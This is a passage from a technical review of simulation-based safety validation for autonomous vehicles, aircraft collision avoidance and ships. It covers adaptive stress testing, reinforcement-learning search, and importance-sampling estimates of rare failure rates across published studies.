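Many of the failures involved pilots' delay in responding to advisories. In one, ACAS X advised the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. In other cases, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out.

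The three-aircraft search exposed a problem with the coordination messages that pairs of aircraft exchange to avoid choosing the same vertical direction. Normally, if one aircraft receives contradictory messages from the other two, it stays level and they go around it. In these encounters all three received contradictory messages, and none of them moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and both they and the TCAS team were working on it. The proof by Jeannin and colleagues could not have revealed the problem because it left out coordination and encounters with several intruders.

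Lee and colleagues give a likelihood for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude crossing and 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the coordination problem. These are probability densities, which depend on the units and the number of steps, so they cannot be read as odds. They can rank failures within one model, but these two came from encounters with different starting models.

AST can also compare two systems. In differential adaptive stress testing, the same seeds drive two copies of the simulator, and a near collision earns the solver a reward in one copy and a penalty in the other. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, keeping the ten best runs from each encounter. They found 28 such runs, from 10 encounters. When they swapped the systems, they found 39, from 22 encounters. The encounter counts are probably the better comparison, because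 several of the best runs from one encounter may be nearly identical.

ACAS X tended to do worse when aircraft were climbing or descending very fast. It waits longer before alerting, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to change course. An engineer looking only at its average results would not have seen this weakness. Developers can also use the differential method on new software releases, to search directly for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

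### From seeds to neural networks

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated behaviour. If seed 41 produces a slight stumble, seed 42 may produce anything, so tree search can keep a useful seed but cannot improve it by making a small change. Each seed also sets the behaviour of every pedestrian, so the solver cannot keep one pedestrian's movement while changing another's.

In the 2019 crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. Their neural network takes the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution over disturbances. The solver draws disturbances from this distribution and runs a batch of simulations. Training then makes the disturbances that led to more reward than expected more likely in the next batch. Because the network works with the disturbances themselves, what it learns about one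 disturbance carries over to similar ones.

They tried three starting arrangements. Effort is the number of calls to the simulator's Step function, and a reward closer to zero means a more likely crash.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: calls | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: calls | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
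| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found a more likely crash than tree search every time. Part of the gap arose because tree search could not reduce the sensor errors exactly to zero, and many tiny errors add up over a run. Even with that noise removed from the calculation, tree search scored −71, −15 and −104.

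The difference in effort is less clear. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1% as many calls as tree search, but in the second arrangement it needed 43% as many. They multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to account for the repeated runs needed to trust its result. Without that factor, a single tree search took about six times as many calls as deep learning in the first arrangement and 16 times as many in the third. In the second, where a pedestrian who simply keeps walking gets hit, it took about a fortieth as many. Tree search also had an easier task, because its count ends at the first collision.

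This network needed to read the simulator's state, so the method was no longer black-box, and each network worked for only one starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) addressed both limitations with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its inputs are the previous disturbance and the starting conditions, so it never needs the simulator's state.

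Koren and Kochenderfer varied five starting conditions: the car's distance and speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the pedestrian's position along and across the road. Splitting each range in half gives 32 regions, and splitting it into thirds gives 243, so training a separate solver for each region soon becomes impractical. They instead trained one network on starting conditions drawn from the whole range and compared it with a separate solver run at the centre of each of the 32 regions.

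| Solver | Regions with a collision | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, at each centre | 21 | −145.80 |
| Earlier network, trained at each centre | 29 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, trained at each centre | 30 | −125.51 |
| One recurrent network for all starts, tested at the centres | 25 | −98.85 |
| The same network, best result from each region | 32 | −91.67 |

The perfect score in the last row comes from trying many starts in each region and keeping the best. Starting only from the centres, the shared network missed seven regions, more than either set of specialised networks. The crashes it found were much more likely, though, and it settled on a solution after about 100 training rounds, while the specialised recurrent networks were still improving after 500. The most likely crash did not start from any of the 32 centres, so a tester who checked only those points would have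 missed it.

### Searching without a hint

All of these solvers used miss distance as a guide. Sometimes there is no good measure of how close a run came to failure, and the solver then has little to learn from until its first crash. Worse, a well-designed car fails only after several unlikely disturbances, and each one lowers the reward, so a solver that has seen no crashes learns to make the pedestrian walk normally.

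*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses Go-Explore, a method from video game research. Go-Explore had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must complete several unrewarded tasks to make progress. The method records the situations it has reached, picks one, returns to it and explores from there. A solver that always starts from the beginning has to find its way through the early steps again before it can try something new at the end.

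To keep the simulator a black box, Koren and Kochenderfer identified each situation by the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. The solver returns to a situation by replaying all the disturbances that led there. It is more likely to pick situations that it has rarely visited or that seem to lead to high rewards.

They compared three solvers on three versions of the crosswalk, allowing each 100 iterations. In the easy version, the pedestrian started 4 metres from the centre of the lane and the solvers could use miss distance. All three found crashes, and deep learning found the most likely one. In the medium version, the pedestrian started 6 metres away and the solvers had to search without miss distance to guide them. Deep learning found no crashes, and tree search found more likely crashes than Go-Explore did. The hard version was the same as the medium one, except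 that it divided the run into 100 steps of 0.05 seconds instead of 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Only Go-Explore found a crash in the hard version.

A tester therefore has to know something about the problem before choosing a solver. Deep learning is best at refining a failure when it has guidance, while Go-Explore works better on long runs without guidance. Koren and Kochenderfer combined these strengths by passing each solver's best failure to the backward algorithm, which searches among similar runs. This second stage improved the result in every case. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) instead uses critical states marked by experts to guide the search.

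### Likely according to whom?

AST searches for the failure that is most likely under the tester's model of the disturbances, so a small error in that model can change which failure it returns. In the three-step example, if the probability of hesitation rises from 0.09 to 0.10 and that of normal walking falls to 0.89, the dash has a probability of 0.0079 and each hesitation run 0.0089. AST then returns a hesitation run instead of the dash. Few testers could measure pedestrian behaviour accurately enough to tell the two models apart.

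In the 2019 crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues assumed a pedestrian model in which accelerations vary around zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 along the walking direction and 0.01 across it.

Their solver does not quite optimise for likelihood under that model either. In place of log P, the crosswalk studies use the Mahalanobis distance, M, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from the average. For a normal distribution, the log-probability falls with M², but the 2019 study with Alsaif penalises each step by log(1 + M).

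Under the normal distribution, a run with three disturbances of one standard deviation each is about 20 times as likely as a run with one disturbance of three standard deviations, if every other step is average. But the reward penalizes the three small disturbances by a total of 2.08 and the single large one by only 1.39, so the solver favors the less likely run. The later studies by Koren and Kochenderfer use M itself as the penalty, which makes the penalties for the two runs equal. With either version, a solver could find the highest possible reward and still not return the most likely crash.

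Another difficulty is that Lee and colleagues assume disturbances at different time steps are independent, given the state. A real sensor fault may last for several seconds. If the model treats each bad reading as a separate unlikely event, a single long fault will seem almost impossible, and the search will avoid it.

Better data can reduce these problems. Lee and colleagues used a model of pilot behaviour based on a large body of radar records, which is a much firmer basis than assumptions about how a pedestrian behaves. For cars, Johansson (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Methods for Virtual Validation of Autonomous Driving*, trained a model of sensor errors on more than 9,000 tracks of vehicles recorded on European roads. The model takes earlier errors into account, so it can represent faults that persist. It also gives the likelihood of a series of errors, which a solver could use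 as its reward. The thesis proposes this use as future work.

### Checking the search against an exact answer

A solver can also get stuck on a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones, and the easy crosswalk in the Go-Explore study shows how far off the answer can be. Koren and Kochenderfer designed it so that average behaviour leads to a crash, which makes the best possible reward exactly zero. Deep learning was still well short of zero after 100 iterations. Refinement in the second stage brought the deep learning and tree search results very close to zero, but Go-Explore's result stayed worse. On an ordinary problem nobody knows the best possible reward, so a tester can't tell how far the search fell short.

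In theory, the kind of tree search that Lee and colleagues used is guaranteed to approach the optimum as the number of iterations grows without limit, but this does not establish how close it will get in 2,000 iterations. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

One way to check a learned search is to test it on a system small enough to solve exactly. Johansson, Molina and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology did this in *Reinforcement Learning as an Alternative to Reachability Analysis* (2021), using a simple adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Reachability analysis computed exactly which starting states could lead to an unsafe outcome under certain disturbances. The learned search agreed well with the exact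 answer, with some approximation error. It also covered a larger region of states and disturbances than the exact method could, and handled saturation, the point at which a control such as the brake reaches its limit.

They then tried a higher-dimensional problem, steering a simplified car. Reachability analysis did not finish in a reasonable time, but the learned search found failures. Johansson describes this result as preliminary. It is also less informative than the first comparison because there was no exact answer to check it against. Both experiments tested whether the search could find failures at all, so they do not show that it finds the most likely one.

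Computation is another concern. The paper reports, from preliminary data, that learning compared favourably with reachability analysis in computing effort. But the thesis notes that even the cruise controller took a relatively large amount of computation, and that the approach may not be feasible with a very complex simulator. On the crosswalk problem, deep learning needed about 800,000 simulation steps, which would take more than nine days on one machine if each step took a second.

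### When the pedestrian is to blame

In two of the three crosswalk arrangements in the 2019 study, the most likely crash was the pedestrian's fault, because the pedestrian turned towards the approaching car and walked into it. Such a crash doesn't reveal a fault that the car's designers could fix. The arrangement with the pedestrian 4 metres away was more useful, because the car hit someone who was walking normally. Koren and colleagues suggest that the car should watch people approaching the kerb as well as those in the road.

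They trace the unhelpful results to the definition of failure. If every collision counts, the search does not favour those the car could have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues therefore changed the reward to account for blame. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of how a vehicle ought to behave, to steer the search towards collisions in which the car had behaved improperly beforehand. They also added a measure of how much failures differ from one another. In a scenario with a car and pedestrians, they report that the new reward found relevant failures more effectively than the existing one.

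However, the search then depends on a rule about blame as well as a model of probability. A car might follow every traffic rule and still hit hesitant pedestrians whom a careful human driver would have avoided. If the reward favours only crashes in which the car breaks a rule, the search may miss these. Testers could run the blame-based search to find faults and the ordinary search to look for dangers that the rules do not cover.

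Searching for dissimilar failures helps with the weakness in the three-step example, because a search that returned the dash and then looked for something different would find the hesitations. In recent work, *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find manoeuvres that make other vehicles crash. They compare methods on the diversity and quality of the failures, as well as the speed of finding them.

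### Ships that behave like ships

Research on ships shows how hard it is to make an opponent both dangerous and realistic. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used AST to test a ship's collision-avoidance system, with the solver controlling other ships nearby. In one of two earlier attempts they describe, by Hjelmeland and colleagues, the solver set another ship's accelerations at fixed intervals. It found collisions, but this kind of control can produce erratic courses in which the other ship keeps steering at its target.

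The second attempt restricted the solver to choosing waypoints. It could set a new waypoint only when the ship reached the previous one, and each had to bring the ship closer to its destination. These limits ruled out the strangest manoeuvres, but the search then found only near collisions.

Sitorus and colleagues keep the waypoints and let the solver control several ships at once. Their reward encourages interception and discourages abrupt course changes. The simulator combines separately compiled models of parts such as the hull, machinery and rudder. Because the solver cannot observe these models' internal states, Sitorus and colleagues use a recurrent network, which can draw on earlier observations to fill in what the current one lacks.

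Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained opponent generalises across encounters and remains effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. Reusing the opponent could save much of the work of testing each software release. But an opponent trained against an old version may concentrate on that version's weaknesses, so a new release could pass the test and still have new faults. They also found that further training improves the opponent, so testers can adapt it to the new release without starting again.

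## From 2018: estimating how often failures occur

Adaptive stress testing gives a developer a list of failures and the likelihood of each. To decide whether to release the software, the developer needs to know whether its total failure rate is below some limit, such as the crash rate of human drivers. Suppose a search finds forty failures in version A of a car's software, each with a probability of one in a billion per run, and two in version B, each with a probability of one in a million. Version A has the longer list, but the failures found in version B are fifty times as likely in total, and either list may be incomplete.

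Plain Monte Carlo sampling estimates the failure rate directly, but it needs about 100 million runs to measure a rate of one in a million to within 10%. Importance sampling can need far fewer runs. It simulates dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in reality, then corrects the estimate for the difference. The idea is much older than self-driving cars, but researchers began applying it to complete driving systems only around 2018.

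### Weighting each failure

With x and p(x) again standing for a run's disturbances and their probability density, let F(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate μ is the average of F under p:

μ = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

The tester chooses a second density, q(x), that makes dangerous disturbances more common. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

μ = ∫ F(x) [p(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx

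But this is now an average under q. The tester can therefore draw N runs from q, give each failure the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and take the average:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ)

If a disturbance is a thousand times as likely under q as in reality, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q gives nonzero probability to every disturbance that can occur and cause a failure.

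In a run with many time steps, the weight is the product of the ratios p/q at each step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows that everything else cancels, so the tester needs to know p and q but not how the simulator works. After 100 steps, the weight is about 38,000 if q makes each disturbance 10% less likely than p does, and 0.00007 if q makes each one 10% more likely. A few runs with enormous weights can therefore dominate the average.

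The best possible q samples only failures, in their true proportions: q*(x) = F(x)p(x)/μ. Every run then fails and has weight μ, so a single run gives μ. Nobody can use q* directly because it depends on μ, the unknown being estimated, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### A failure 4.75 standard deviations out

Suppose a run has a single disturbance that follows a standard normal distribution, and the car crashes whenever the disturbance exceeds 4.75. The failure rate is then 1.02 × 10⁻⁶.

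Now draw the disturbance from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, with the same standard deviation. Half the runs crash. The weight is one bell curve divided by the other:

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 4.75)²/2) = e^(11.28 − 4.75x)

A crash at 4.75 has a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and a crash at 6 has a weight of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. The average weight of a crash is 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. Since half the runs crash, the estimate converges to half that average, which is the true rate.

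The variance of a single weighted result is about 5.4μ², so the relative error after N runs is √(5.4/N). Reducing that error to 10% requires about 540 runs. At 30 seconds each, they take four and a half hours, compared with more than 90 years for plain sampling.

### A failure mode that never turns up

If the car also crashes whenever the disturbance falls below −4.75, the true rate doubles to 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who doesn't know this and keeps sampling around 4.75 has about a 1 in 10²¹ chance per run of drawing a value below −4.75. After 540 runs, the estimate will still be about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 50% too low, with a calculated error of 10%. After 54,000 runs, the calculated error will have fallen to 1%, but the estimate will still be about 50% too low.

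The estimate is still unbiased, because a crash below −4.75 would have a weight of around 10¹⁵, enough to make up the missing half on average over an enormous number of experiments. But the tester calculates the error from a single experiment, whose results include no crashes of the second kind.

Delecki and colleagues found a real case of this with an inverted pendulum, which a controller has to keep upright while random torques push it. The pendulum can fall to either side, but one of the methods they tested sampled falls to only one side. Over ten trials, its estimates averaged 54% below the true failure rate, with a spread of just 5 percentage points, so a tester who repeated the experiment would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

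Helal and Elvira (2025) explain in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that a method can converge on one failure mode and neglect the others if it has a single sampling distribution and keeps moving it towards the best sample so far. Their method, which is for reliability engineering in general, uses several sampling distributions at once. In the two-sided example, drawing half the runs around 4.75 and half around −4.75 brings the error back to 10% with 540 runs. This works only if the tester or the algorithm has found both modes.

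### Cross-entropy on a Californian highway

The method that missed half the pendulum's falls was a version of the cross-entropy method. It starts by sampling ordinary conditions and keeps the most dangerous few percent of the runs. It then adjusts the sampling distribution to make runs like these more common, and repeats the process. Because the runs get closer to a crash each round, the method can make progress before any run crashes. Each adjustment is meant to reduce the cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions.

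Earlier studies had applied the method to cars only in simple two-dimensional simulations of lane changes and car following. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied it to whole driving systems, including their neural networks for perception, in a photorealistic simulator. The car under test drove along a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with five other cars controlled by neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. The sampler could change the other cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and it could change how they drove by altering 404 of the driver network's parameters.

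O'Kelly and colleagues tested one driving system that relied mainly on lidar, a laser scanner, and one that also used a camera. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. In the scenarios the trained sampler generated, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The trained sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, and the paper bases its claim of a speed-up of that size on this result.

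The cross-entropy method's advantage over plain sampling depends heavily on how rare the event is. For the lidar system, plain sampling with 1.3 million runs estimated the probability of a time to collision below 0.14 seconds at 12.4 ± 3.1 in a million. With 100,000 runs each, the cross-entropy method estimated 19.8 ± 8.9 in a million and plain sampling 20 ± 14.1. With a threshold of 0.20 seconds, where dangerous events are 150 times as common, the cross-entropy method's error was slightly larger than plain sampling's.

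At 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate was 19% below the figure from 1.3 million plain runs, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. The gap could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the sampler drew too few of some kinds of dangerous event.

The speed-up also leaves out the runs used for training. For the lidar system, the sampler was trained in 100 rounds of 5,000 runs before the 100,000 runs used for the estimate. Using all 600,000 runs for plain sampling would have given a smaller error, even at the 0.14-second threshold. Training was more worthwhile for the camera system, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the lidar system, so training took only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 further runs, the variance at the lowest threshold was about a sixth of that from 50,000 runs of plain sampling.

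### Bridges between ordinary runs and failures

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, makes a rare event easier to measure by breaking it into steps. Suppose one run in ten comes within five metres of a pedestrian, one in ten of those comes within three metres, and so on, until the sixth step is a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the tester could draw 1,000 independent runs at each step, they could measure the rate to within about 23% with 6,000 runs, while plain sampling would need more than 18 million. The hard part is drawing new runs at each step that satisfy all the conditions so far and still occur in their true proportions.

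Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the sharp thresholds with gradual ones. If d(x) is how far a run stays from failure, each intermediate distribution is proportional to

p(x) · e^(−β d(x))

When β = 0, this is the ordinary distribution. As β grows, runs far from failure become rarer, until almost only failures remain. The algorithm sets each new β from the results so far and moves its sample of runs towards failure in small random steps. It estimates how much probability is lost between two neighbouring distributions by comparing both with a "bridge" distribution between them. A neural network reshapes the distributions so that they overlap more, which makes this comparison more accurate.

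To choose its steps well, the algorithm needs the slopes of d, meaning how much d changes when each disturbance changes slightly. Many simulators, especially those that render images, cannot provide these slopes. The tester then has to train a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's result, and take the slopes from that.

In theory, the advantage over plain sampling grows in proportion to 1/(μ(log μ)²), so it should be about 250 times as large at a failure rate of one in a million as at one in a thousand. Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, and repeated each test ten times. The percentages below are root-mean-square errors relative to the true rate.

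| System | Failure rate | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing driver A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The mountain car is a toy problem in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. Sinha and colleagues tested a controller that other researchers had formally proved would always succeed from a range of positions. The proof assumed that the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed instead, the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs.

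The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind described by 100 numbers. The engineers wanted to know whether either design failed less than once in 100,000 landings. Neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that both failed at least that often. Plain sampling could establish this only for the worse rocket.

Of these systems, the racing drivers are the most like a self-driving car, since both steer from images using neural networks. Their average scores were almost identical (903 and 899), but driver A had a disastrous lap more than twice as often as driver B. These rates were also the hardest to estimate, with errors of 35% and 48%. Each run took up to a minute, and the slopes came from a surrogate model. Even the "true" rates came from only two million plain runs, which produced roughly 50 failures for driver A and 19 for driver B. These error percentages therefore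 cover only the variation between trials, not any consistent bias.

### Working backwards from the crash

If the tester knew the probability of failure from every state, sampling failures would be easy. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) calls this probability v(s). It is 1 in a failure state and 0 once a run has ended safely. In any other state, it is the average of v over the possible next states, so dynamic programming can compute it backwards from the end, as it did for the ACAS X table.

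The sampler then chooses disturbance x in state s with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that x leads to. Multiplying these probabilities along a run that fails makes all the values of v cancel except the first and last. The result is the ordinary probability of the run divided by v(s₀), the failure rate from the starting state. This is the ideal distribution q*.

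Computing v is the hard part. In this study, the car under test turned left onto a two-lane road while four other vehicles approached. The car followed simple rules in a simple simulator, and the other vehicles could speed up, slow down, signal misleadingly or change whether they were going to turn. Each vehicle had 900 possible states, so two had 810,000 joint states, but all five would have had almost 6 × 10¹⁴. Corso and colleagues therefore solved the problem separately for the car paired with each of the other vehicles. A neural network trained on runs of the full scene then combined the four solutions.

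| Sampling method | Two vehicles: runs that failed | Five vehicles: runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

Making all disturbances equally likely produced more crashes than plain sampling, but those crashes were very improbable. Dynamic programming found crashes that were much closer in likelihood to those from plain sampling. In one dynamic programming crash, a car signalled a turn but drove straight, so the car under test pulled out in front of it.

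Except in the first row, the percentages measure how well each sampler found failures, not the failure rate. Corso and colleagues left a precise estimate of that rate to future work. With an exact v, every run from a state that can lead to a crash would end in one, so the 22% result also shows how far the computed v was from exact. To keep the five-vehicle problem manageable, they let only one of the other drivers deviate at each time step, which rules out crashes where two drivers make a mistake at the same moment.

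### Traffic that misbehaves only when it matters

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved the largest speed-ups, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their simulated traffic, almost every vehicle behaves like the human drivers in recorded data almost all the time. At selected moments, the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the car under test may make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of this manoeuvre, and importance weights correct the result. Changing so little of the traffic keeps most of the ratios p/q at or near 1, so the weights stay manageable.

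Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such a network. In most moments of highway driving, nothing another vehicle does can cause a crash in the next second, so training on these moments adds noise and no useful information. Dense reinforcement learning removes them and links the critical moments directly. In a preliminary experiment where the only goal was to cause crashes, it discarded 99.3% of time steps. The network then learned to make the car crash more often, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

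To reduce the variance of the estimated crash rate, the training penalises crashes that have large weights. If the network being trained also determines which runs it is trained on, it can avoid the penalty by never producing those crashes, and the estimated rate is then too low. This happened when Feng and colleagues tried it. They solved the problem by collecting the training runs with a fixed rule that gave the hostile manoeuvre a 1% chance, whatever the network had learned.

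Feng and colleagues first tested a simulated driving model over 400 metres of two-lane highway. It crashed about once in six million runs in ordinary simulated traffic, and about once in 300 in the trained traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence, they needed an average of 91,000 runs, against 190 million for plain sampling, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up was about 940 times on 25-kilometre trips and about 2,400 times in simulations of a busy German roundabout.

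These counts exclude training, which ran on 500 processor cores. The same trained traffic worked on a second driving model without retraining, with a speed-up of about a thousand times, so a developer might be able to reuse the training for several releases. Feng and colleagues also checked the crash rate against 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. At the rate they measured, those runs would contain only about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly check the overall crash rate but not the rate of each type of crash.

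Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual. The car received their positions by radio, and software drew them into its camera image. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculate that plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track, over 100,000 times as many.

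The crash rates from the tracks are for a real car, but in simpler traffic than the simulations used. Feng and colleagues estimated that realistic traffic would still have required around 10,000 laps, which was too much work for a university group, so they used simplified models of following and lane changing instead. The virtual vehicles also could not reflect laser or radar beams, so the tests could not show how well lidar and radar would detect real vehicles.

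### A different push in every state

The cross-entropy sampler missed half the pendulum's falls because its distribution of torques at each time step didn't depend on the pendulum's state. A steady push to one side eventually topples the pendulum that way. Delecki and colleagues instead used a neural network that takes in the current state and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution over the next disturbance. The network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning, so the sampler covered falls in both directions.

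The algorithm trains the network on a set of runs that it keeps updating. It generates a new run with the current network and compares it with an old one, favouring runs that are both likely in real operation and close to failure. If the new run compares well, it usually replaces the old one. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the updated set more probable. The final estimate also uses all the runs generated during training, so the budget includes training.

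Delecki and colleagues tested each method in ten trials of 50,000 runs. The table shows the average absolute error as a fraction of the true failure rate, which they estimated from 10 million plain runs.

| System | Failure rate | Numbers per run | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
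| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

An earlier method based on reinforcement learning had errors between 41% and 94%. The state-dependent sampler was the most accurate on all four systems, including the two with hundreds of numbers per run, where importance sampling usually works poorly. On the pendulum, its error was about as small as the comparison can detect, because the 10 million plain runs contain only about 196 failures, so the failure rate estimated from them is uncertain by 7%.

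The sampler also shows how the systems fail. At the crosswalk, it steered the pedestrian into the road and then slowed them down, which kept them in front of the car longer. With the F-16, it increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should have pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

The method has to read the simulator's state, which testers cannot always do. A normal distribution also has only one peak. If a pedestrian in a given position could cause a crash by either stopping or running, but not by walking normally, the network would have to concentrate probability on one option or spread it thinly over both. Delecki and colleagues suggest more flexible distributions as future work. All four simulators are fast enough to run 10 million times, so the study does not show how the method would perform with a full driving system.

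### A guarantee after a finite number of runs

The usual error estimate for importance sampling relies on an approximation that holds for large samples, and it can be badly wrong if a failure mode is missing. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit on the failure rate that holds for any number of runs. With confidence 1 − δ,

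μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. To keep W small, the method draws only a share α of the runs from the region where failures are expected and the rest from ordinary conditions, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). The ordinary runs also give every failure mode some chance of appearing.

The guarantee assumes that the runs are independent, that the tester knows both probability densities exactly, and that the simulator labels each failure correctly. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a cruise controller and a small four-rotor aircraft. For the aircraft, where the true failure rate was about 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the standard method for plain sampling. On the cruise controller, the limit approached the true rate much faster than the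 standard method's limit did.

Both systems failed in about one run in a hundred, which plain sampling can measure easily. The guarantee is much less useful for rare failures because of its last term. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, that term is about 17/N, so showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes at least 17 million runs. Plain sampling can show the same with three million runs if none of them fails. The difficulty isn't specific to this formula. If the tester may be wrong about where failures lie, only the ordinary runs can be relied on to reveal failures elsewhere, and finding a one-in-a-million failure that way takes millions of runs.

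### A rate under assumed conditions

All of these methods estimate how often a system fails in a particular simulator when disturbances follow a particular distribution p. If p is wrong, the weights are wrong too. In the example with a threshold of 4.75, if the real disturbance has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure rate is 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly eight times the estimate. This 10% error in the assumed spread affects the result far more than the sampling error, which importance sampling had kept within 10% using 540 runs.

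The studies differ in how well they justify their choice of p. Corso and colleagues chose their probabilities by hand because they had no suitable data, giving a moderate change of speed a 1% chance per time step and a sharp one 0.1%. O'Kelly and colleagues learned driving behaviour from recorded traffic but picked the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. Feng and colleagues used large driving datasets for their simulations. Sinha and colleagues assume that p is known, and warn that people could become overconfident in the system if p doesn't match real conditions.

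A tester can check how much the estimated failure rate depends on p without running the simulator again. The disturbances and outcomes are already recorded, so the tester only has to recalculate the weights with a different p, as long as the original runs cover the cases that matter under the new one. Sinha and colleagues also point to methods for finding the worst failure rate over a set of plausible distributions. A release decision could then be based on a range of rates instead of a single one.

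Comparisons between two versions of a system may be more reliable than either version's estimated failure rate, since both versions face the same assumed conditions. As O'Kelly and colleagues argue, a sampler can still find dangerous situations efficiently when p is inaccurate, so the failures it finds may be useful even if the estimated rate is not.

Reweighting cannot account for conditions the simulator leaves out. Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, so their estimated crash rate includes no crashes caused by rain.

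## 2021: using failures from a cheap simulator to search an expensive one

All of these methods run the simulator thousands or millions of times. When Koren and colleagues tried NVIDIA's DriveSim in 2021, each step took about nine seconds. At that speed, the 800,000 steps that deep reinforcement learning needed for the crosswalk scenario would take 82 days.

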